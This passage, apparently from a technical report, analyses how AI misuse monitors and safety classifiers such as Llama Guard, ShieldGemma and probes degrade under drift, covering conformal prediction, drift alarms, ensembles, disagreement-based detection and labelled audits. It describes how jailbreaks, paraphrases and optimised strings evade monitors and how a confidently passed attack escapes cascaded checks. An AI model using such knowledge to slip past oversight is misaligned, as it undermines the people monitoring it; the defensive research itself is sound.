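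The argument holds for any monitor, good or bad, as long as the ranks are equally likely. If attackers find prompts that the monitor confidently misjudges, the new scores will rank tenth or eleventh much more often, and coverage will fall even though the threshold hasn't changed.

Even without drift, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With ten scores and a 90% target, one calibration set in ten gives a threshold that covers less than 79% of new items. With 1,000 scores, coverage is typically within about a percentage point of the target.

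### High coverage that misses every bad item

If one item in a thousand is bad, as in the earlier table of error counts, prediction sets containing only "harmless" would have 99.9% coverage, well above a 90% target, but would miss every bad item. Drawing the calibration set from live traffic does little to prevent this, because 1,000 random items would include only about one bad one, and the threshold would depend almost entirely on the harmless items.

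*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A model that has memorised 90% of a population can reach 90% coverage while failing on everyone else.

Class-wise calibration fixes this by setting a separate threshold for each label, using only calibration items that truly belong to that class. Suppose all ten scores above came from harmful prompts. At a 90% target, the threshold for "harmful" is 0.70, so the set includes that label whenever the monitor gives it a probability of at least 30%. At least 90% of harmful items will then have "harmful" in their sets, however rare they are. But if the monitor also gives "harmful" a probability above 30% for 2% of harmless items, reviewers will have 2,000 more sets to check for every 100,000 harmless items.

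Class-wise thresholds remain valid under class-mix shift, because bad items still look the same when their share changes. They fail when the bad items change, as in the table, where recall fell from 90% to 30%. A finite threshold also requires at least nine bad examples for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target.

### Reweighting old examples to match new traffic

Weighted conformal prediction tries to restore coverage after an input shift. It gives more weight to calibration items of a kind that has become more common. The weight is a density ratio:

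w(x) = how common x is in new traffic / how common x was in old traffic

The weights are then scaled so that they add up to 1 together with the new item's own weight:

w̃ᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new))

The threshold is the smallest score q for which the calibration items scoring at or below q have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

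Suppose the two highest of the ten scores came from chemistry prompts, and chemistry grows from 20% to 60% of the traffic. Chemistry prompts then get a weight of 3 and the others 0.5. For a new prompt on another subject, the weights add up to 10.5. The nine lowest scores have 7/10.5, or 67%, of the total weight, which is below the 80% target, so the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.70. For a new chemistry prompt, the weights add up to 13, and even all ten calibration items have only 77% of the total, which is still below the target. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the set contains both labels because two chemistry examples are too few to support a narrower answer.

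Gibbs and Candès point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) that this method requires labels to depend on inputs in the same way as before, and the density ratio to be known or very accurately estimated. The usual way to estimate the ratio is to train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If that classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives odds of 3 to 1 that an input is new, the estimated ratio is 3.

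### When the weights collapse

Leong tried this on the four safety classifiers from his benchmark of drift alarms. After a shift, he fitted a logistic regression to distinguish the embeddings of old and new prompts, and kept the resulting weights between 0.1 and 10. With three of the four classifiers (Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma), nearly all of the 300 calibration prompts got the minimum weight of 0.1. This happened with all three kinds of shift he tested: published jailbreaks, paraphrased harmful prompts, and prompts with optimised strings.

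The embeddings have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, enough for a logistic regression to separate the old prompts from the new ones perfectly, so it gave every old prompt almost no chance of being new. Once all the weights are equal, they no longer favour the calibration prompts that resemble the new traffic.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common check on such weights. It measures how many items effectively contribute to the result, and a high value is normally good. Here it was about 300 out of 300, which would have looked reassuring, but it was high because the weights were all the same.

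The weights restored little of the lost coverage in most cases. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.175, and the weights raised it only to 0.19. Part of these small gains came from the formula itself, because Leong gave the new item a fixed weight of 1, while the 300 calibration items had a total weight of 30. This moved the threshold from about the 90th percentile of the calibration scores to the 93rd, whatever the new prompts looked like. Only the fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier recovered substantially, from 0.395 to 0.785 on paraphrases, but it gained only 2 percentage points on prompts with optimised strings.

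Leong then reduced the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they varied most before fitting the logistic regression. On published jailbreaks, this raised coverage from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. The 0.690 seems to be ShieldGemma's coverage without any weights. His main results imply that the collapsed weights had already raised it to 0.765, so the reduction may have added 13 points instead of 20.5. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again when he kept 64 directions, and Llama Guard's collapsed again when he kept 128.

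The repaired weights also reduced Llama Guard's effective sample size to about 20, so its threshold depended on few examples. Leong didn't measure how many sets contained both labels or neither, and some of the extra coverage may have come from sets that were too large to be useful.

A control experiment suggests that part of the collapse is unrelated to drift. Leong randomly split ordinary prompts into fake "old" and "new" groups. On Text-Moderation's embeddings, the logistic regression separated the two groups with 94% accuracy on its training data but barely beat chance on held-out data. It still pushed 30% of the weights to the floor. Leong did not run this control on Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

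The experiment is a limited test of weighted conformal prediction because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. The class mix therefore changed completely along with the wording, and reweighting harmless examples cannot show how a classifier scores harmful ones. Leong also clipped the weights, fixed the new item's weight and did not correct for the unequal sizes of the two samples, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to his version. He used only one kind of shift to test whether the reduction to 32 dimensions restores coverage.

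### Adjusting to errors as they happen

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in their 2021 paper. The method adjusts the error rate αₜ that it uses to pick each threshold:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the error rate the operator wants, errₜ is 1 if the last prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size, set to 0.005 in the paper. With α = 0.1, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. Each success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

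The method keeps the long-run share of errors close to α on any sequence of data, even one chosen by an attacker. The proof has two steps. The first shows that αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ drops below 0, the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every label, so the next item can't be a miss and αₜ rises. If αₜ goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next item must be a miss and αₜ falls.

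The second step adds up all the updates over T items:

αₜ after T items = α₁ + γ × (αT − number of errors)

The left side is bounded, so the number of errors must stay near αT. Rearranging gives the bound:

|share of errors − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right side is 181/T. After 10,000 items, the share of errors is between 8.2% and 11.8%. After 1,000 items, the bound only ensures that it is below about 28%.

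Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, predicting how much each price would move the next day. They show four stocks on which a version with a fixed error rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two years at a time, stayed within the range expected from chance.

Forecasters can check a stock market prediction a day later, but the operator of a misuse monitor rarely finds out whether its verdicts were correct. If the operator used those verdicts as the true labels, the conformal method would record few errors and shrink its prediction sets, even while the monitor was missing attacks.

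### Meeting the target with useless sets

Suppose a monitor that chooses between two labels has drifted so badly that it confidently picks the wrong one for every item, and the true label enters the set only when the threshold is infinite. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, adaptive conformal inference makes 23 errors in a row, which takes αₜ just below 0. The next several sets contain both labels, and αₜ climbs back to 0. From then on, each error is followed by nine sets with both labels. Long-run coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but nine sets out of ten give the operator no information, and the tenth contains only the wrong label.

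*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) proves that a method can meet its average coverage target exactly even if every set it produces is either empty or contains every possible answer. Average coverage doesn't guarantee coverage on rare bad items here either. The operator could run a separate adjustment on bad items only, but it would then take 1,810 of them for the bound to guarantee coverage within 10 percentage points of the target. At 100 bad items a day, that takes about 18 days, and someone has to find and label every one, including those the monitor missed.

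Newer methods address other weaknesses. Gibbs and Candès (2023) discuss the criticism that the original method may reach its target by swinging between sets that are too large and too small. Their improved version runs several step sizes in parallel and favours those that have worked best recently. Liang and colleagues keep one threshold until its recent error rate strays too far from the target, then start a new calibration set. Both methods still need the true label after every item.

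Gui, Barber and Ma showed in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (November 2026) that strict control of the error rate can be harmful even when nothing has drifted. An ideal rule with exactly a 10% chance of an error on each item makes about 1,000 errors over 10,000 items, but chance typically moves the total by around 30 in either direction. If the operator allows a deviation of 315, the rule can run almost undisturbed, but if the operator allows only 8, the method must often interfere. After too many errors, it has to output a set with every label, and after too few, it has to output an empty set to force an error.

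Gui and colleagues express the allowed deviation as κT^(1−β), where κ is a constant and a larger β means stricter control. The two limits in the example correspond to β = 0.3 and β = 0.7, with κ = 0.5. They compare a method with the ideal rule by counting the items on which only one of the two covers the true label. When the data don't drift, the lowest achievable count grows in proportion to T^max(1/2, β). Up to β = 1/2, strictness doesn't affect this growth rate, because learning the right threshold already produces about √T such items. Above 1/2, the count grows faster as β increases.

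Adaptive conformal inference does worse than the best possible method, which uses ordinary split conformal prediction and departs from it only when the next item could break the limit. If adaptive conformal inference shrinks its steps over time to give the same kind of long-run guarantee, its loss grows as T^((1+β)/2), where T is the number of items. At β = 0.7, ten times as many items multiply its loss by about 7, compared with 5 for the best method. Gui and colleagues' simulations, with 250,000 items each, fit these rates.

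### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Conformal scores can also serve as a drift alarm that stays valid however often the operator checks it. Each new item gets a p-value, the share of scores at least as high as its own, with ties broken at random. Only one of the ten calibration scores above (0.70) is higher than a new score of 0.50, so the new item's p-value lies between 1/11 and 2/11, depending on how its tie with itself is broken. As long as the data are exchangeable, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

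A conformal martingale turns the p-values into a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with a capital of 1. To bet that p-values will be low, it multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p after each item, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1 and no betting strategy can expect to make a profit. Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can make the capital large:

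probability that the capital ever reaches c ≤ 1/c

An operator who sets the alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false alarm. If drift pushes every p-value down to 0.1, the capital passes 100 after 14 items. But with this bet, the capital typically shrinks by about 4% on each unchanged item, so it grows over time only if at least 12% of items have p-values of 0.1. Smaller bets can detect rarer changes but take longer.

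*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines martingales with weighted conformal prediction. An ordinary martingale raises an alarm after any change, including harmless ones. WATCH runs one martingale on the inputs alone. When that martingale detects a change, WATCH starts estimating density ratios to reweight the p-values of a second martingale, which needs true labels. If the reweighting accounts for the change, the second martingale raises no alarm. If both raise alarms, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting. If only the second does, the likely cause is a meaning shift.

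On medical spending data with a simulated harmless shift, the ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm and WATCH did not. The table shows the average number of labelled items each method needed to detect harmful meaning shifts in three datasets, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%. The last column gives results for an older method that tracks coverage errors directly.

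| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Tracking coverage errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH detected changes three to five times as fast as error tracking, but no faster than the ordinary martingale. Its advantage over the ordinary martingale is that it ignores harmless shifts. Its lead over error tracking nearly disappeared on two of the datasets under a weaker standard, which limits the frequency of false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one.

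None of these datasets involves an AI monitor, and each true value arrived right after the prediction. WATCH also shares the problem of estimating density ratios, although a bad estimate should at least set off its second martingale. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem, which had left out an assumption about the order of past data. They report that the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

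Leong tested a martingale on his four safety classifiers. It needs only their scores, not labels, and he didn't have to tune it for each classifier. It raised false alarms in at most 1% of 200 streams per classifier, compared with 2% to 9.5% for his KS alarm. However, he drew those streams from the same 500 scores he used as the reference, which favours the martingale. The martingale was also much less sensitive than the KS alarm on the larger classifiers. When changed items gradually rose to 20% of the traffic, it detected the change in 13% of streams for Llama Guard and 30% for ShieldGemma, compared with 97% and 100% for the KS alarm.

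### Four years of rejecting unfamiliar malware

The main long-term test of a conformal method on real drift comes from malware detection. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, collected 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained a linear classifier on the apps from 2014, left it unchanged, and tested it on apps from the following 48 months.

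Their system, Transcendent, gives each verdict a p-value by comparing the app with calibration apps of the predicted class. It doesn't produce prediction sets. If the p-value is below a cut-off for that class, the system rejects the verdict and sets the app aside for an analyst. Barbero and colleagues chose the cut-offs on data from 2014 to get the best F1 score on the remaining apps while rejecting less than 15%. They tried three ways of dividing the data for calibration. The table gives average F1 scores over the 48 months.

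| | Ten parts, pooled | One split | Ten parts, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apps, no rejection | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Apps kept, using p-values | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Apps rejected, using p-values | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Apps kept, using the classifier's probabilities | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

With the first two versions, F1 on the kept apps stayed above 0.8 for two years, while the classifier alone became worse than guessing within a year. Analysts would have had to examine an average of 26 rejected apps a day, which is more than the 20 implied by the 15% limit but fewer than the 80 that Barbero and colleagues cite as an average company's capacity. The share of rejected apps grew each year, which is a sign that a classifier is going out of date.

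The F1 scores of 0 in the table show only that the classifier would have caught none of the rejected malware. They don't support Barbero and colleagues' conclusion that every rejected app would have been misclassified, because F1 doesn't count harmless apps that a classifier correctly passes.

The Transcendent paper credits p-values for the method's large advantage over ordinary probabilities. For a linear classifier, however, the method measures how unusual an app is by how close it lies to the decision boundary, so rejecting low p-values amounts to requiring a minimum distance from the boundary for each predicted class. With a single calibration split, a suitable cut-off on the classifier's own confidence would reject exactly the same apps. At least part of the advantage must therefore come from the paper's way of converting distances into probabilities or choosing cut-offs. Because the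 method relies on distance from the boundary, malware far on the harmless side gets a high p-value and passes. Transcendent probably worked well because much of the new malware fell near the boundary, and other kinds of drift may not have that effect.

Herzog and colleagues later tested four conformal scores on Android apps, with less encouraging results. Even with these scores, most errors were outside the group of least confident verdicts.

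Transcendent has no coverage guarantee under drift. It treats a low p-value as a sign that exchangeability has failed. Barbero and colleagues compared it with a method that relies on exchangeability to limit the number of errors among the verdicts it keeps. On the Android data, that method's kept and rejected verdicts had similar F1 scores, so it failed to identify the apps that had drifted. Barbero and colleagues also found that the original evaluation of this approach had made the task too easy by joining two different collections of apps to simulate drift. By their measure, the training and test malware in that evaluation differed almost four times as much as in their own data.

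### Buying a new guarantee with labels

Audited conformal prediction, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in June 2026, restores the guarantee by collecting labelled examples from the new traffic. It keeps the old classifier and randomly splits the new examples into two parts. The first trains an audit model to predict whether the old classifier is right about a given item. The second is the calibration set. Because its examples come from the new traffic, they are exchangeable with later items as long as the traffic doesn't change again.

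One version turns the audit model's estimate into new label probabilities. If the old classifier labels a prompt "harmless" and the audit model estimates a 60% chance that this is right, the new probabilities are 60% for "harmless" and 40% for "harmful", however confident the old classifier was. Another version sets separate thresholds for items on which the audit model rates the classifier as reliable and unreliable, so it can give larger prediction sets to the items the classifier is likely to get wrong.

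Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 200 to 5,000 new labels on synthetic data and 200 to 2,000 on images. In one test, a tumour classifier trained at one hospital received 10% of its images from another. Ordinary conformal prediction, recalibrated on the new data, also reached 90% coverage overall, but its coverage was well below that on images the classifier often got wrong. The audited versions covered more of those images without making the sets much larger on average. Retraining the classifier on the few new labels gave larger sets that didn't distinguish easy images from hard ones.

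The guarantee for hard items depends on how well the audit model identifies them. Zhou and colleagues' bound allows coverage in a group to fall below the target by up to (1 + α) times the share of all items that the audit model puts in the wrong group, divided by the group's share of the traffic. Suppose hard items make up 10% of the traffic and the audit model misplaces 2% of all items. At a 90% target (α = 0.1), the guarantee for hard items drops to 68%. If the group makes up only 0.1% of the traffic, misplacing 0.1% of all items removes the guarantee. A random sample of 2,000 new items would contain about two from such a group, too few to train an audit model to recognise it.

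## Ensembles and disagreement between monitors

An operator can run several monitors on the same traffic without collecting any labels. Averaging their scores may give better verdicts and more accurate confidence than a single monitor. Disagreement between their verdicts can serve as an alarm, since at least one of the monitors must be wrong. Both uses work only if the monitors make different mistakes.

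### What averaging can reduce

Suppose each of M monitors gives a logit with a random error of variance v, and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r. The sum of the errors has M variances of v and M(M − 1) covariances of rv. Dividing by M² gives

variance of the average = v(r + (1 − r)/M)

| Monitors | r = 0.1 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | v |
| 2 | 0.55v | 0.95v |
| 5 | 0.28v | 0.92v |
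| 10 | 0.19v | 0.91v |
| Unlimited | 0.10v | 0.90v |

With r = 0.1, five monitors remove 72% of the variance. With r = 0.9, no number of monitors can remove more than 10%.

The formula assumes that the monitors' errors average out to zero, which is false if drift shifts all the monitors in the same direction. The invented monitor from earlier had logits averaging +2 for bad items and −2 for good ones, with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging five such monitors with r = 0.1 lowers the standard deviation to 1.06 and raises recall from 84% to 97%. If drift then lowers every logit by 4, the ensemble's recall drops to 3%. A single monitor would still catch 16% of bad items, because its wider spread leaves more of them above the threshold.

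Averaging logits also gives the most influence to the most confident monitor. If two monitors give a logit of +2 and a third gives −5, the average is −0.33 and the item passes as harmless. The third monitor has the most influence here, but its confidence may not justify that influence. Lek and colleagues counted how often guard models were wrong with over 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was one of the most accurate models, but its rate was much higher than that of their own model.

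### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) describes a deep ensemble, which consists of copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. The copies tend to agree on familiar inputs but may differ on unfamiliar ones. If one copy gives an item a 99% probability of being harmful and another gives it 5%, the average is 52%, which correctly indicates doubt.

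In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with other methods. They tested two image classifiers on 80 combinations of distortion type and strength, and the advertising click predictor on data with randomly replaced categories. The table shows the calibration error across these altered datasets. A quarter of the datasets had an error above the upper quartile.

| Data | One network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
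|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Ad clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

(Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages the results over many runs.)

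Ensembles did best overall in the study and stayed the best calibrated on badly distorted images. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the advantage didn't come from size alone. Five networks gave most of the gain. But calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. On the click data, the ensemble was no better calibrated than one network, although it ranked items better at most levels of shift. The click task is the closest of the three to misuse monitoring, because it has two labels and the positive cases are a minority.

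Ensembles can also be confidently wrong. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other kinds. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Why probes on one model fail together

Training linear probes from different random starts doesn't produce a varied ensemble. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has only one best solution, so every run on the same data ends with practically the same probe.

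Even probes with somewhat different weights respond to drift in much the same way. If an update changes the activations by a vector e, a probe's logit changes by w·e. When e is equally likely to point in any direction, the correlation between two probes' logit changes equals the cosine similarity of their weights. Suppose we add a second probe, with weights (1.8, 0.7, 1.1) and b = −1, to the earlier example's probe, which has weights (2, 0.5, 1). The cosine similarity of their weights is 0.99. Before the update, the original probe flags the prompt with 95% confidence and the new one with 92%. After representation drift changes the prompt's activations to (−0.5, −1, 0), they classify it as harmless with 92% and 93% confidence. Averaging their outputs doesn't correct the error, and they agree too closely for a comparison to reveal it.

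An operator could fit probes to different layers, but each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so a change early in the model can affect all the probes. A classifier that reads only the user's text doesn't have this problem.

### Finding monitors with different errors

Giving monitors different inputs seems to help. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons from a model. With every monitor and pair set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, averaging the logits of a probe and a small text classifier stopped more attacks than averaging those of two text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less rank-correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose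 each pair's weights on the test set, which makes the results look somewhat too good, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and text classifier.

The experiment didn't involve an update to the monitored model. In the version that Anthropic tested on production traffic, the final logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. If an update lowered the probe's logits by 4 and didn't change the classifier's, the final logit would fall by 2.2, so including the classifier would prevent just under half of the drop. The update might also affect the classifier, because it reads the model's replies as well as the user's text. The two monitors may also share some errors, since the probe was trained on labels from another text classifier.

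Google's monitors have different weaknesses too. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2% of known jailbreaks and 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same prompts as text, missed 9% of the jailbreaks and 21% of the rewritten attacks. Flash must have caught at least half of the rewritten attacks that the probe missed. If the two monitors' errors were independent, about 9% of the rewritten attacks would get past both, but the share could be as high as 21% given the published rates.

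Changing the training data can also produce different monitors. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the pair of instructions used to train a deception probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe for all types of deception improved AUC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. But they picked those probes after seeing the results, and an operator would need to know in advance which type of deception to expect.

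The evidence for relying on a different architecture or developer is weaker. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On a second set of answers from 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Among the 349 models, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8. More accurate models had more similar errors even after the researchers accounted for these factors, so two excellent monitors from different companies may still make many of the same mistakes.

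These were general knowledge questions, and the result doesn't apply directly to monitors. When there are only two labels, two wrong monitors always agree, so the useful measure is how often both are wrong. Leong tested safety classifiers and found no strong evidence that a second classifier was better at exposing the first one's errors if it had a different architecture, but four models are too few to rule this out.

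*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) finds that any fixed pool of classifiers has an accuracy ceiling and calculates how much a complementary classifier adds. Its method learns from labelled examples which classifiers to consult for each prompt. On seven tasks, this gave better accuracy for the cost than simpler ways of choosing classifiers. But the learned rule could go out of date, just like the monitors it combines.

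### What a disagreement rate can tell

When there are only two labels, monitors A and B disagree exactly when one of them is wrong:

disagreement rate = A's error rate + B's error rate − 2 × share of items both get wrong

Suppose two monitors are each wrong on 5% of items, including 1% that both get wrong. They disagree on 8%. After a severe shift, each is wrong on 45%, including 41% that both get wrong, and they still disagree on 8%. When they disagree on 8% of items, their average error rate must be at least 4%, but it could be as high as 96%.

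The rate at which an ensemble's members disagree equals their error rate if the share of members that call an item harmful matches the share of such items that are harmful. Suppose 80% of the members call an item harmful, and 80% of such items are harmful. A random member is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two random members disagree with the same probability, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2. If drift lowers the share that is harmful to 20%, the members are wrong 68% of the time but still disagree 32% of the time.

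The method therefore needs the ensemble to stay calibrated. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that calibration failed on two shifted image collections. Agreement still ranked the models well by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. Agreement may therefore help an operator choose between monitors even when it can't give their error rates.

Rare attacks make a drop in recall hard to detect from disagreements between monitors, as they do for alarms based on the distribution of scores. Suppose the monitor from the earlier table of error counts, whose recall fell from 90% to 30%, is paired with a second monitor whose recall stays at 90%. If both have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the number of disagreements among 100,100 items rises from 1,998 to 2,046, and chance alone moves such a total by about 44.

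Reading the individual disagreements is more useful than counting them. After the drift, the second monitor flags 1,053 items that the first one passes, and 63 of them are attacks. That is about one in 17, compared with one in 1,400 among all the items the first monitor passes.

### How D3M turns disagreement into an alarm

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, June 2025) introduced D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. D3M compares many possible versions of a classifier that all fit the original data. If these versions disagree much more on new data, the original data is not enough to determine the right answers there, and accuracy may have fallen. Disagreement should stay low when a shift is harmless.

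The developer first trains a neural network whose last layer outputs a normal distribution over each logit instead of a single value. For each input, the deployed classifier uses the average prediction as its verdict.

D3M next measures how much disagreement to expect without drift. It takes a random batch of inputs that resemble the training data but were not part of it, and draws 5,000 sets of logits from the distributions. For each set, it converts the logits into labels and computes the share that differ from the classifier's predictions. It keeps the highest share, then repeats the process for 1,000 batches to find how high that maximum usually gets.

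After deployment, D3M collects a same-sized batch of new inputs and computes the highest share in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result falls in the top 10% of the earlier maximums. It needs neither new labels nor the original training data.

For example, suppose a batch has 50 inputs and each drawn label has a 5% chance of differing from the verdict. The highest count of differing labels in 5,000 draws is typically 10 out of 50, and the alarm level is 11. If drift doubles the chance to 10%, the highest count is typically 14, and the alarm goes off. But if drift moves the inputs far to the wrong side of the boundary and the chance falls to 1%, the highest count is typically 5, and the classifier appears more reliable than before.

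D3M draws logits separately for each input, so inputs with confident verdicts hardly ever produce disagreement. All the versions also share one network up to the last layer. If that network represents a new attack as if it were an ordinary request, every version will probably pass it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that varying only the last layer limits diversity, and add randomness to the labels to compensate. Ovadia and colleagues' results also suggest caution, because networks with a randomised last layer made more confident errors than an ordinary network on their newsgroup data.

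### D3M's guarantees and detection rates

The theory assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same, which excludes meaning shift. If accuracy then falls, the correct labelling rule must disagree with the classifier more often than before, while still fitting the original data. D3M still has to find a rule among its versions that does both.

The proof of the reverse claim, that more disagreement means lower accuracy, relies on a condition that no real shift can meet. Nguyen and colleagues require the disagreement rate to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, and ε is the error allowed on the original data. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, including a disagreement between two fixed models, so the disagreement rate can't rise by more than κ.

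The guarantee about false alarms therefore doesn't cover every shift that leaves accuracy unchanged. With enough training data, the alarm goes off at about the chosen rate if no model that fits the original data disagrees with the classifier more often on the new data than on the original data.

For harmful shifts, the chance of an alarm approaches 100% with enough old and new data if the highest possible disagreement rate rises. Otherwise, the chance stays close to the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the operator collects. These proofs apply to two-class problems and to an idealised version that searches through all suitable models, not to the sampling method that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

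The next table shows the share of batches in which D3M, Detectron and an alarm based on the uncertainty of a deep ensemble detected a harmful shift. Detectron is an earlier method that trains new models to disagree on each batch.

| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | D3M, 200 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Deep ensemble, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% | 64% |
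| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% | 68% |
| Tumour images, another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 82% |

D3M's detection rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well D3M detected these same shifts, and they counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on the original data. Results also varied widely between runs. On the heart disease data with 50 inputs, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points.

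The researchers also tested D3M on models that used hospital records to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. The study did not include language models or safety monitors. If one request in a thousand is an attack, most batches of 200 would contain none, so D3M would have the same trouble with rare attacks as other alarms.

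### When every monitor is wrong

Agreement between monitors is good evidence only if they would rarely be wrong together. Suppose each of two monitors misses a share p of attacks, and their misses have correlation r. The share that both miss is then

p² + r × p(1 − p)

With 100 attacks and p = 10%, the first monitor misses ten. If r = 0.1, the second catches about eight of those ten. If r = 0.9, it catches only about one, and both monitors label the other nine harmless. In one of Leong's tests, a second safety classifier flagged 37 of 49 inputs that the first had wrongly passed, but comparing the two could not reveal the other 12, which both had passed.

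Using one monitor to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers, and each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct.

### The cost of a second monitor

Ten networks need ten times as much computation and storage as one. D3M needs far less, because it runs the main network once and repeats only the last step. A probe also adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues warn that checking all traffic with a language model as capable as the monitored one could double the total cost.

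Developers reduce this cost by running the expensive monitor on only part of the traffic. Kramár and colleagues' combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. Anthropic's probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. This combined system cost 3.5% as much as Anthropic's previous system, while a single large classifier on all traffic cost 150% as much. Newer models and better engineering account for a factor of three in the difference between the two, and the combination itself accounts for a factor of about 14.

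As with the Gemini probe, an attack that the first monitor confidently passes never reaches the second, so the operator sees no disagreement to investigate. Running both monitors on a random sample of the traffic that the first handles alone would expose some of these attacks. But if 100 of 100,000 daily requests were attacks, a 1% sample would contain only about one attack a day.

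## Labelled audits, recalibration and retraining

To measure a monitor's current recall, an operator has to find bad items, including some that the monitor missed, and get them labelled correctly. Most of the methods described so far are designed to avoid this work because bad items are rare.

### What ten bad items can show

If one item in a thousand is bad, a random sample of 10,000 items contains about ten bad ones. At a minute per item, labelling the sample takes about 170 hours. Suppose the monitor flagged nine of the ten, which gives an estimated recall of 90%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a share p measured on n items, with z = 1.96:

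(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.9 and n = 10, the interval is (1.092 ± 0.267)/1.384, or 60% to 98%. If the monitor flagged only seven of the ten, the interval would be 40% to 89%, which overlaps with most of the first one. A monitor whose recall has fallen to 70% still has a 15% chance of catching at least nine of ten bad items. The table shows how many random labels are needed for a narrower interval.

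| Bad items in the sample | Random labels needed | 95% interval if the monitor caught 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 60% to 98% |
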